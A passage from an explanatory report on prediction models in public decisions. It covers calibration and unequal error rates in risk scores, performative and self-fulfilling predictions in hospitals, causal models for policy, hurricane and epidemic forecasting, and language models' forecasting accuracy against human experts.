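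Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal explains the reversal. The civil servants answered in February 2021, weeks after the government fell, and many mentioned the affair in their comments. Those who had not heard of public bodies using algorithms showed no significant difference between the algorithm and the experts (6.9% and 8.8%). But the civil servants also differed from the citizens in their training and experience. Nobody knows whether officials would answer the same way today.

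The experiments also can't show whether people rely too much on scores in general, because every participant saw one. The researchers told participants that the score was 95% accurate, yet about nine in ten chose someone other than the lowest-scoring teacher. Anyone who believed that figure had a good reason to follow the score, so some participants might have relied on it too little. A tax official is also in a different position from a board member who sees two kinds of evidence side by side, because the official starts with a flagged claim and looks for what is wrong with it.

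Evidence from courts gives more reason to worry about stereotypes. In Kentucky, judges were more likely to accept a low risk score for a White defendant and to override a similar score for a Black one. In experiments by Green and Chen, members of the public followed an algorithm more closely when it rated a Black defendant high risk or a White defendant low risk.

### Calibration and equal error rates

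Even if officials followed a score consistently, it could be calibrated for two groups and still make one kind of error more often for one of them. Suppose a score puts each defendant's risk of arrest if released at either 10% or 60%, and both figures are accurate in each group. Overall, 20% of group A and 40% of group B would be arrested if released. If a court flags everyone scored at 60%, it flags 10% of the people in group A who would not be arrested, and 40% of those in group B.

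| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flagged | 200 | 600 |
| Flagged people who would be arrested | 120 (60%) | 360 (60%) |
| Unflagged people who would be arrested | 80 of 800 (10%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| False alarms among people who would not be arrested | 80 of 800 (10%) | 240 of 600 (40%) |
| Missed cases among people who would be arrested | 80 of 200 (40%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |

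In both groups, people who are flagged have a 60% risk of arrest. But among people who would not be arrested, those in group B are four times as likely to be flagged as those in group A. A defendant in group B could fairly call the score biased, though the court would also be right to reply that it treats people with the same risk the same way.

No cleverer model can remove the conflict unless it predicts perfectly. Let p be the share of a group who would be arrested, x the average score of those who would not be, and y the average score of those who would. If the score is calibrated, the group's average score equals p:

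(1 − p)x + py = p

Errors are equal in this sense if x and y are the same in both groups. But the equation can hold for two different values of p only if x = 0 and y = 1, meaning the score is never wrong. With a finer scale, a court might find one cut-off at which the two groups happened to have the same rates of false alarms and missed cases. Flagged people in the group with more arrests would then have a higher average risk than flagged people in the other group.

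The court could also make one of the error rates match by treating people with the same risk differently. If it flagged only a random quarter of group B's high scorers, false alarms in that group would fall to 10%, but missed cases would rise from 10% to 78%. Which error matters more depends on what a flag leads to. A defendant can lose his freedom or a family its benefits because of a false alarm, but in a tutoring programme, missing a child who needs help is the worse mistake.

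This arithmetic does not justify every gap between groups. Wisconsin's system gave White and non-White students different probabilities when their chances of graduating were the same, which is a failure of calibration. Perdomo and colleagues say institutions should correct it and cite multicalibration as one method. The recorded rates may also be unfair. If police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, a score that predicts arrests perfectly will still overstate that group's offending relative to other groups.

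### Whether to predict individuals at all

Some researchers think that agencies should not use risk scores to make important decisions about people. Angelina Wang and colleagues, in a 2024 paper cited by Liu and colleagues, argue against the legitimacy of "predictive optimization" in consequential domains. The agency cases provide several reasons for that view. The recorded outcome may be a poor substitute for the one that matters, as with repeat reports in Allegheny County. A risk score does not identify who would benefit from action. An agency can also harm a person because of what similar people did, and once it has acted on the forecast, that person has little chance to prove it wrong.

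Sometimes an agency can do without individual predictions. Perdomo and colleagues found that adding test scores, race and other personal facts to a Wisconsin student's school and district improved predictions only slightly. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. They calculate that directing help by school would raise graduation at least as much as using individual risk scores, provided the help works equally well for any student who is not already very likely to graduate. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this would also be "much more actionable", since a state can send money or training to a school.

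That finding depends on how segregated Wisconsin's schools are, and the researchers caution against applying it to places such as New York City. Targeting whole schools would also miss a struggling student in a successful school. A judge or a hotline worker can't target groups instead, because each decision concerns one defendant or one family, and it would be hard to defend jailing someone because of a neighbourhood's arrest rate.

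Defenders of risk scores reply that officials without them also make predictions, often bad ones. In the Colorado trial, teams without the score were hardly more likely to investigate high-scoring children than low-scoring ones, although the score predicted later harm. Grimon and Mills calculate that in California, most children with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated. Some of those reports may have given no reason to act, so the figure may overstate how much a better choice could have prevented. But in Dane County, the judge made fewer mistakes than the PSA would have made alone. The strength of the defenders' reply therefore depends on how local officials compare with the score.

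An agency may also have to decide whether to spend its next dollar on a better model or on more staff. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, compare these options by the share of the neediest people the agency finds. The table applies their basic model, in which outcomes and prediction errors follow bell curves, to an agency that wants to find the neediest fifth of the population.

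| | People the agency can assess | Variation in need that the model explains (R²) | Share of the neediest fifth found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 25% | 43.6% |
| More capacity | 40% | 25% | 69.0% |
| Better prediction | 20% | 45% | 54.4% |

Here the extra capacity finds about 2.4 times as many additional people as the better model does. It is the better investment unless it costs more than 2.4 times as much, which is possible because the agency would have to assess twice as many people. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues found that small improvements in prediction matter most when a model explains almost none or almost all of the variation in outcomes. Most existing systems explain about 20% of it (an R² of about 0.2), and at that level a small increase in capacity usually achieves more than an equally small improvement in R². Records of several hundred thousand German jobseekers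 gave similar results.

The comparison assumes that assessing someone who turns out not to be in need does no harm. That assumption is reasonable for an offer of job counselling, though each unnecessary appointment takes up staff time. It is unreasonable for fraud inquiries and child-abuse investigations, because doubling capacity would also subject many more innocent families to them.

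## When a prediction changes the outcome it predicts

A prediction that a patient will die can change how doctors treat the patient, and so whether the patient dies. A prediction whose use changes the outcome it predicts is called performative. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

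A prediction can be self-defeating, helping to prevent the outcome it predicts, or self-fulfilling, helping to bring it about. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives an example of each. In the first, a hospital predicts that a patient will be readmitted and arranges follow-up care that prevents it. In the second, a high predicted risk of death leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies.

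When doctors withhold treatment because of a prediction that the patient will die, the patient's death does not show whether the prediction was right. The patient might have lived with treatment, or might have died anyway a few days later. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* counts both cases as self-fulfilling, because the prediction changed either the outcome or the way it came about. The hospital's records look the same in both cases, so doctors cannot tell from them whether treatment would have worked.

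### How a harmful model can seem to improve

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give less palliative radiotherapy because of its side effects. It decides to reserve radiotherapy for the patients with the best predicted survival. Patients with slow-growing tumours live longer, so they get the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre treats the wrong patients.

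Suppose the centre has 1,000 patients, half with each kind of tumour. Radiotherapy doesn't affect survival with slow-growing tumours, but with fast-growing ones it raises six-month survival from 20% to 40%. The centre used to treat everyone, and the model learned from their records. Now the centre treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 50%.

| | Stated survival | Survivors before the model | Survivors after |
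|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours | 60% | 300 of 500 | 300 of 500 |
| Fast-growing tumours | 40% | 200 of 500 | 100 of 500 |
| All patients | 50% | 500 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 |

When a model sorts patients into only two groups, its AUROC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, as van Amsterdam and colleagues show. Here, sensitivity is the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours, and specificity is the share of those who died who had fast-growing ones:

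AUROC before = ½ × (300/500 + 300/500) = 0.60

AUROC after = ½ × (300/400 + 400/600) = 0.71

The model causes 100 extra deaths, yet it now ranks patients better because those deaths are in the group it already ranked lower. Giving radiotherapy only to patients with fast-growing tumours would have halved the use of radiotherapy without causing any extra deaths.

A useful model can seem to get worse in the same way. Suppose that, without early treatment, 200 patients have a 40% risk of septic shock and 800 have a 5% risk. If the model's warnings lead doctors to treat the first group early and this cuts its risk to 10%, the number of shock cases falls from 120 to 60. The AUROC also falls, from 0.77 to 0.57, because the two groups' risks are now closer. A hospital that judged models by how well they rank patients would therefore switch off this model and keep the harmful one.

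A rising AUROC can be a good sign. If the cancer centre had treated nobody before, and then began treating only patients with a good prognosis, a rise would mean that those patients were doing even better. Interpreting the change therefore requires knowing how doctors treated patients before. Even then, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend interpreting AUROC this way only when looking back at models that hospitals deployed without a proper trial.

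The proof assumes that the model divides patients into two groups, that doctors previously treated everyone or no one, that they now follow the threshold exactly, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Real doctors treat some patients and not others, and they override models. "Harm" also means only a worse result on the predicted outcome, so withholding a treatment with severe side effects could count as harm and still be right. Within these limits, the problem does not require extreme treatment effects, since some harmful models in simulations gained more than 0.1 in AUROC without them. Doctors already use some scores to decide whom to treat, such as the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor prognosis from treatment that doctors expect to be futile.

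### Calibration before and after deployment

A calibration check would have exposed the problem at the cancer centre, where the model predicted a 40% chance of survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. But the useful shock warning would have failed the same check, because it predicted a 40% risk and only 10% of those patients went into shock.

The second result of van Amsterdam and colleagues explains why. For a group of patients, let r₀ be the rate of the predicted outcome before the model came into use and r₁ the rate afterwards. Let t₀ and t₁ equal 1 if doctors treat the group in that period and 0 if they do not. If nothing else changes, then

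r₁ − r₀ = (t₁ − t₀) × (rate with treatment − rate without)

For the fast-growing tumours, this is (0 − 1) × (40% − 20%), a fall of 20 percentage points in survival. If the same model is calibrated both before and after deployment, the same stated probability equals both r₀ and r₁, so r₁ = r₀. Then either doctors treat the group as they did before, or the treatment has no effect on the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model that stays calibrated is not useful for treatment decisions.

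That conclusion does not hold in some cases. When several kinds of patient share a score, only their average outcome has to stay the same, so the model could help some and harm others equally. A model can also improve outcomes that it does not predict. If the cancer centre stopped radiotherapy only for slow-growing tumours, survival would not change and the model would remain calibrated, but 500 patients would avoid the side effects.

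The result also does not apply to most diagnostic models. An ovarian tumour is already benign or malignant when a surgeon sees ADNEX's estimate, so the model can stay calibrated while leading to better operations.

A rule that requires a model to stay calibrated therefore makes sense for diagnosis but could penalise a successful warning system. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency focuses on monitoring predictive performance. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* adds that regulators do not specify how hospitals should detect a decline in performance. For a warning system, a better rule would ask hospitals to report whether there were more or fewer cases than predicted, along with changes in treatment and in patients' outcomes. Fewer cases may mean that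 the warnings work, while more would be a reason to investigate. Neither result is conclusive, because the patients or other parts of their care may also have changed.

### What retraining does

When predictions don't match outcomes, developers usually retrain the model on recent data. Let p be the model's predicted probability for a group, and r(p) the outcome rate when doctors act on that prediction. Retraining replaces p with r(p), so it leaves the prediction unchanged at a stable point, where p = r(p).

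At the cancer centre, the model first predicts a 40% chance of survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. Doctors withhold radiotherapy, and 20% survive. The retrained model predicts 20%, doctors still withhold radiotherapy, and 20% survive again. The model is now perfectly calibrated, but its new data contain no evidence that treatment would double these patients' survival.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar hypothetical case involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital reserves ECMO for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model gives a patient with severe lung failure and a past stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, so the patient does not get ECMO and dies. After retraining on such cases, the model puts the chance at 0%. Because similar patients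 don't get ECMO, the hospital will not find out if the treatment improves enough to save them.

Retraining may also never settle. Suppose doctors treat patients for shock only when the predicted risk is at least 20%. The model predicts 40%, doctors treat, and the rate of shock falls to 10%. The retrained model predicts 10%, doctors stop treating, and the rate returns to 40%. If doctors instead responded gradually, so that a predicted risk of p led to an actual rate of 40% − p/2, successive predictions would be 40%, 20%, 30%, 25% and so on, converging to about 27%. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if small changes to the model have only small effects on the data and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. Otherwise, it may not.

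A stable model is not necessarily the most accurate one available. Let L(a, b) be the average error of model a on the data that result from using model b. Then s is stable and b is best if, for every alternative model m,

stable: L(s, s) ≤ L(m, s)

best: L(b, b) ≤ L(m, m)

The stable model has lower error than any other model on the data that results from its own use, whereas the best model has the lowest error when each model is tested on the data that its own use would produce. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time if the forecast is 50%, and each extra percentage point in the forecast adds 0.2 points to the true chance. The stable forecast is 75%, which matches the true chance. The "best" forecast is 83%, although the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. The higher forecast makes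 the outcome more predictable, which lowers the Brier score from 0.188 to 0.183.

"Best" here means most accurate, and a model could become the most accurate by making bad outcomes more certain. Consequence-invariant training would rule out choosing a model this way. The best model is also hard to find. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can confirm stability by retraining one model, but to confirm that a model is best, they have to know what would happen under every alternative. However, stable models can be far less accurate than the best one, as *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) notes.

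In 1928, long before machine learning, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because publishing them could make them false. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that an algorithm can always find forecasts that pass a chosen set of calibration checks even though they influence outcomes, if it may choose among forecasts at random. In the shock example, it could state 20% for a random two-thirds of the high-risk patients and 19.9% for the others. Doctors would treat only the first group, and 20% of all these patients would go into shock. The forecasts would pass any check that did not distinguish 19.9% from 20%, but a third of the patients would miss a useful treatment by chance. Perdomo also shows that forecasts can pass such checks while explaining none of the variation in outcomes.

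### Evidence from real deployments

The examples of harm so far are hypothetical or simulated. Van Amsterdam and colleagues used only generated data, and Balcarcel and colleagues reported no actual case of patients losing ECMO. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated doctors treating more of the patients flagged by a published hospital model. The model's AUROC fell sharply as treatment became more common and more effective, although the model had not changed. The simulation shows that successful treatment can make an accurate model look less accurate, but not how often this happens in hospitals.

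A change in accuracy after launch is weak evidence that predictions are changing outcomes. *Development and validation of a machine learning model*, a study of software that predicts when patients will leave hospital, found that the software's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was 9% lower after deployment. The researchers suggest several causes, including differences between the live database and the one used for training. If staff had worked towards the predicted dates, the score might have risen.

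Stable accuracy is just as hard to interpret. *Development and validation of a machine learning model* reports that a model for early detection of sepsis performed similarly before and after launch at five hospitals. At its chosen threshold, the model caught 91% of sepsis cases and correctly cleared 94% of the other patients. The paper presents this as a success, and it does suggest that the software worked on live data, but it could also mean that the alerts prevented few cases. The check covered three weeks and only 98 patients with sepsis. Some may already have had sepsis when the model flagged them, and for those patients even a useful alert would not have changed the predicted outcome.

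Randomised trials give clearer evidence. In the Northampton County trial, the scores increased foster placements of high-risk children and reduced new reports. A forecast of placement there would therefore have been partly self-fulfilling, and a forecast of new reports partly self-defeating. The estimated effects of Wisconsin's dropout warnings were too uncertain to show either pattern.

Nobody could ethically run a trial that withdrew treatment at random from patients who might survive. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions may have influenced, and learning from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prognosis. This would leave less data, and doctors may have chosen to treat the patients they had other reasons to think would live.

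### Remedies and their costs

Any remedy has to recover information that normal use of a model hides. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) identifies a basic trade-off between changing the world with predictions and learning about it from the resulting data.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues think the best test is a randomised rollout, which gives the model to only some caregivers. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (2026) points out that an institution can also compare decisions before and after a launch, but other treatments or policies may have changed at the same time. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that randomised trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. The results also may not apply to other hospitals.

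A hospital can instead keep using a model but withhold its scores from a few randomly chosen patients. Their outcomes show whether the stated risks are still accurate without the model's influence. Ansari and colleagues object that this may put patients at risk once the scores have become part of normal care. In the shock example, estimating the untreated risk to within 10 percentage points would take about 92 high-risk patients. If doctors treated none of them early, about 28 more would go into shock. The harm would be much smaller if a missing score only delayed a nurse's check.

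Ansari and colleagues propose estimating the missing outcomes instead:

rate without the model = observed rate among flagged patients − (model's effect on the overall rate / share flagged)

In the shock example, the model flags 20% of patients, 10% of those flagged go into shock, and using the model lowers the overall rate of shock by 6 percentage points. The formula gives 10% − (−6% / 20%) = 40%, the flagged patients' original risk. In simulations, the method recovered the model's true accuracy. But a hospital first has to know how well the treatment works, and estimating that from ordinary records requires assuming that they include everything that influenced both treatment and outcome, which no one can fully test. Adding treatment to the model as another predictor can make matters worse, because doctors treat the sickest patients and the model may learn that treatment is a sign of danger.

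A model can also predict what would happen under each possible action. For a patient with liver disease, Liu and colleagues suggest predicting survival with no transplant, an immediate transplant and a delayed one. At the cancer centre, such a model would have predicted a 60% chance of survival for patients with slow-growing tumours, with or without radiotherapy. For patients with fast-growing tumours, it would have predicted 40% with radiotherapy and 20% without, so doctors would have known whom to treat. These models ideally need large randomised trials of the treatment with detailed patient records. Without such trials, the models depend on the same untestable assumption.

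An easier precaution is to tell users how doctors treated the patients in the training data. *2-Step Agent* (2026) proves that a perfectly calibrated predictor can be consistent with either a helpful or a harmful treatment. For example, a predicted survival rate of 40% could come from patients who all received a treatment that raised their survival from 20% to 40%, or from untreated patients whose survival the treatment would have lowered from 40% to 20%. A doctor who guesses wrongly whether those patients were treated could mistake a harmful treatment for a helpful one, or the reverse.

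Governments can also ask for forecasts that change the outcomes they predict. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a government that imposes social distancing if a forecast puts the chance of many Covid-19 cases above 50%. In this simplified example, distancing always prevents a large outbreak, and without it one always happens. No single forecast can be right, because any forecast above 50% leads the government to prevent the outbreak, and any forecast of 50% or below leads it not to act, so the outbreak happens.

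A conditional forecast avoids this problem by stating that there will be many cases without distancing and few with it. Both statements are true whatever the government decides. Climate scientists similarly forecast temperatures under different levels of pollution. This works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the action it names. If people read it and stay at home before the government decides, the forecast for "no distancing" could still turn out wrong.

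Conditional forecasts are also harder to score, because we see the outcome of only one action. Suppose a forecaster knows that the chance of a large outbreak is 30% with distancing and 95% without. An honest forecast leads the government to impose distancing and gives an expected Brier score of 0.21. If the forecaster falsely puts the chance with distancing at 99%, the government does nothing, so nobody tests the false claim and the expected score improves to 0.05. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot generally prevent this. One of their solutions is to reward the forecaster partly for how well the decision turns out, which requires the government to agree in advance on how to value the results.

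Some Covid-19 forecasters took a simpler approach and predicted only a short time ahead, before new policies could have much effect. These forecasts are easier to check against what happened, but they leave a government less time to act.

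## Forecasts for policy analysis

A government needs a forecast to know how many people will be out of work next year. To know whether a job subsidy would lower that number, it needs a causal estimate, which compares the outcomes with and without the subsidy. In 2015 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues illustrated the difference with two decisions about rain. The chance of rain is enough to decide whether to carry an umbrella, but someone deciding whether to pay for a rain dance needs to know whether dancing causes rain, which they can't learn from even a perfect weather forecast.

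The decision to evacuate a town before a hurricane depends mainly on the storm forecast, because officials already know that people who leave will not drown there. Decisions about most taxes, subsidies and school reforms depend more on whether the policy would cause the intended result.

### A calibrated model with the wrong advice

Suppose a ministry gives grants to towns where it expects unemployment to jump. Its officials hear privately when a town's large factory is about to close, and they send most of the grants to such towns. The table shows 1,000 hypothetical towns.

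| | Towns with a grant | Unemployment jumped | Towns without a grant | Unemployment jumped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory about to close | 160 | 64 (40%) | 40 | 24 (60%) |
| No closure expected | 40 | 2 (5%) | 760 | 76 (10%) |
| All towns | 200 | 66 (33%) | 800 | 100 (12.5%) |

The grants work in both kinds of town. But the ministry's database doesn't record the private warnings, so a model trained on it can learn only the risks in the bottom row. It predicts a 33% risk for towns with a grant and a 12.5% risk for towns without one, and it is perfectly calibrated.

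A minister who mistook the gap for the effect of the grants would abolish them. Unemployment would then jump in 200 towns instead of 166, whereas giving every town a grant would cut the number to 120. The model's forecasts were accurate as long as officials kept allocating grants in the old way. They were the wrong basis for deciding whether to keep the grants, because officials had been allocating them in response to the same risk that the model was predicting.

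### What an explanatory model adds

An explanatory, or causal, model states what influences what, so that an analyst can work out what would happen if somebody set the policy differently. Here it would say that a coming closure affects both the chance of a grant and the chance of a jump in unemployment. If the ministry had recorded the closures, an analyst could calculate the risk within each kind of town and weight it by how common that kind is:

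risk if every town gets a grant = 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 5% = 12%

risk if no town gets one = 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%

The grants therefore lower the average risk by 8 percentage points, whereas the calibrated model seemed to show a rise of 20.5.

This calculation assumes that nothing else affected both the grants and unemployment, and we cannot confirm that from the database. The bottom row of the table would be identical if officials had picked towns at random and the grants had done serious damage. LawZero's Scientist AI would have the same problem, because records that fit two causal theories equally well would not change the theories' relative odds.

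Randomly assigning the grants would settle this point but not others. Grants might draw jobs away from neighbouring towns, in which case a national scheme would achieve less per town than a trial in a few places. People also adapt to a policy once they expect it, as the economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976. A company that learned grants follow closures might announce a closure to get a grant.

### Manski's criticism of false certainty

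The economist Charles Manski has long argued that policy analysts hide such assumptions behind exact numbers, a habit he calls "incredible certitude". One of his examples is the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimate that the 2010 US health reform would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. The CBO gave no range, although the law would change the behaviour of millions of patients, employers and insurers.

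The office does give a range for economic growth, and anyone can check that range against actual growth a year or two later. But it gave the $138 billion as a single figure, which nobody can check in the same way because the budget without the reform never happened.

Manski's alternative is to start with what the data show without any assumptions. Unemployment jumped in 66 of the 200 towns that received a grant, and nobody knows what a grant would have done in the other 800. If every town got a grant, the rate of jumps could be anywhere from 6.6% to 86.6%. If none did, it could be between 10% and 30%. The effect of the grants therefore lies between a fall of 23.4 percentage points and a rise of 76.6. If the analyst assumes that a grant never causes a jump in unemployment, the range shrinks to between a 23.4-point fall and no effect. Stronger assumptions would narrow it further, but fewer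 people would believe them, which Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility.

Ranges this wide frustrate ministers, and budget rules often require a single figure. An analyst can still give one, as long as they also state how much it would change under other reasonable assumptions. Manski cites the Bank of England, which has published its inflation forecasts as fan charts, which show a range of possible paths.

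### Forecasts that events can test

Some forecasts get tested constantly and others almost never.

| Forecast | When the outcome is known | What limits the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Path of a hurricane | Within days | Number of storms in a season |
| Covid-19 cases in a US state | 1 to 4 weeks | Number of waves |
| Questions in a forecasting tournament | Usually within months | About 100 questions shared with experts |
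| Result of a planned experiment | Months or years | Number of separate studies |
| Effect of a law on the budget | Never fully | Nobody sees the budget without the law |

Hurricanes are a favourable case for testing forecasts. The US National Hurricane Center issues a new forecast every six hours while a storm is active, and after each season it scores its own forecasts and its computer models (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025, *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview*). Evacuating a city doesn't change the storm's path, so people can act on a forecast of that path without affecting its accuracy.

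In its first season, 2025, Google DeepMind's hurricane model, which learned from past weather, predicted the paths of Atlantic storms more accurately than the other main models. It also beat the National Hurricane Center's official forecast at nearly every range, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). It led again in 2026. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) cites figures from a former branch chief at the Center showing that, through early September, the model beat the official track forecasts by up to 30% at five days and roughly matched them on storm strength. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are, on average, about as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

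In October 2026, conventional models at first forecast that Hurricane Isaias would head towards south-eastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model forecast landfall in the western Florida Panhandle, where the storm came ashore (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). One storm is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the model's scores over two seasons. Lowry (2026) warns in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* that not all other AI models have done as well.

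According to the National Weather Service, the centre tested the new AI systems with its partners before using them in live decisions, and began adding them to its guidance during the 2025 season. Its forecasters therefore had access to the model that was outperforming them. They may have relied on it too little, though they had good reason to be cautious about a new model in its first season.

The model expresses uncertainty by producing many possible tracks. Its newest experimental version makes 64 at a time, so if 16 cross a county, the raw estimate is a 25% chance of a hit. Google DeepMind's *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center better predict Hurricane Melissa* shows such a set of tracks for Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025 as a Category 5 hurricane. Track error measures only how far the main forecast was from the storm, so the results above do not show whether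 these percentages are calibrated.

A mayor deciding whether to evacuate usually sees the centre's products instead of the 64 tracks. The best known is a cone around the expected path. The centre has traditionally sized the cone so that it would have contained about two-thirds of the official forecasts from the previous five years, much as conformal prediction sets a cut-off from past errors. A cone built this way has the same width however hard the storm is to predict, and it narrows only slowly when forecasts improve. The centre also publishes the chance of damaging winds at each location, which an official can compare with a threshold.

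The intensity of storms that strengthen rapidly remains hard to forecast. In 2025, the centre's Atlantic track forecasts were more accurate than its average for the previous five years at every range, but such storms made its intensity forecasts less accurate, according to a summary by the research institute CIRA.

### Epidemics

During the Covid-19 pandemic, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from dozens of research teams and combined them. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published the combined forecasts on its website. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US* (Velma Lopez and colleagues, 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts that 24 teams made between August 2020 and December 2021, predicting cases one to four weeks ahead.

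Combined forecasts of COVID-19 cases did better than most individual ones, and most teams beat a simple baseline. But while cases were rising in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of the 95% intervals contained the actual number of cases. The intervals were much too narrow just when hospitals needed to know how many beds to prepare. An official who had checked the intervals against case counts over a quiet summer would have had no warning of this.

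The 9.7 million forecasts also provide much less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would, because cases in neighbouring states tend to rise and fall together and the period included only a few large waves. A team that misjudged Omicron could be wrong in fifty states at once for the same reason.

Many of the teams used explanatory models, in which infected people infect others at some rate and the number of people who can still catch the disease falls. Modelers can use such a model to estimate the effect of closing schools by lowering the infection rate. But they have to supply the size of that reduction, and a good forecast for next week does not show that they got it right. Schools usually closed while frightened people were also staying at home, and case counts alone are not enough to separate the two effects.

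### Language models against expert forecasters

Storm and epidemic models each predict one kind of event. A language model can attempt almost any question, including many that a ministry would ask. Until recently the best human forecasters were clearly better at this. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which a team of the ten best AI systems, called bots, answers the same questions as ten professional forecasters. For a yes-or-no question that turns out yes, the bots' score is

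100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

A negative score means that the bots gave less probability to what happened. The last column converts the average score into a typical shortfall.

| Tournament | Bots' average score | Shortfall in probability |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 11% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 9% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 16% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 18% |
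| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the summer gap between the bots and the professionals is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so the bots could be slightly better or slightly worse. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. The professionals had some advantages. According to *FutureEval spring results*, they had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts, while each bot had to answer within an hour and a half.

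On another test, ForecastBench, several AI systems have become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, also reports that a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms. The institute last collected human forecasts in 2024, so it has to adjust statistically for the differences between the questions the humans and the AI systems answered.

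Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their answers, whereas they normally work in teams. In *Not So Fast*, the company also suspects the AI systems of copying market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts on ForecastBench had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Good Judgment has a commercial interest, but other evidence supports part of its complaint. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had clearly beaten the price they were given, and neither had the superforecasters' median. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) compared language models with an outside forecast that the researchers had already calibrated, on 4,974 questions. The best model alone had a Brier score of 0.095, worse than the outside forecast's 0.076,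 and combining the two improved on the outside forecast by only about 3%.

A ministry could simply read the price where a prediction market exists. AI would help most on questions without a market, where the model has no price to draw on either. The Metaculus results are more encouraging here, because the organisers hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. But all these scores mix calibration with discrimination, so matching experts' scores does not by itself show that a model is well calibrated.

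### Predicting the results of experiments

Language models can also forecast causal effects directly by predicting the results of randomised experiments that have not yet been published. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4 to simulate participants' responses in 70 US survey experiments, which covered 469 effects and about 119,000 people. The model's predictions correlated strongly with the actual results, including those published after its training ended, and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. The correlation was weaker in 15 very large studies, but still similar to that for experts' forecasts.

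However, GPT-4 overstated the effects, which were about half as large as it predicted, according to Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology. A health department could use such a model to choose the best of ten vaccination messages and still be wrong to run the campaign. If the campaign pays for itself only when it raises uptake by at least 3 percentage points, a predicted rise of 4 points would favour going ahead, but the true rise would be about 2.

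Newer models seem to forecast effect sizes more accurately. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave six models the published plans of economics studies and compared their forecasts with results released after each model's knowledge cut-off. The main sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers, nearly all on randomised trials. GPT-6 Astra, tested on the 21 newest papers, had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. On an exam where pupils' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, that is less than one point.

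Many of the real effects were small, so always predicting "no effect" would also have been close much of the time. Astra's average squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting zero and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. Part of the remaining error came from chance variation in the trials. When Astra predicted an effect 0.10 standard deviations larger, the real result was about 0.086 larger on average, so its predictions were still slightly exaggerated.

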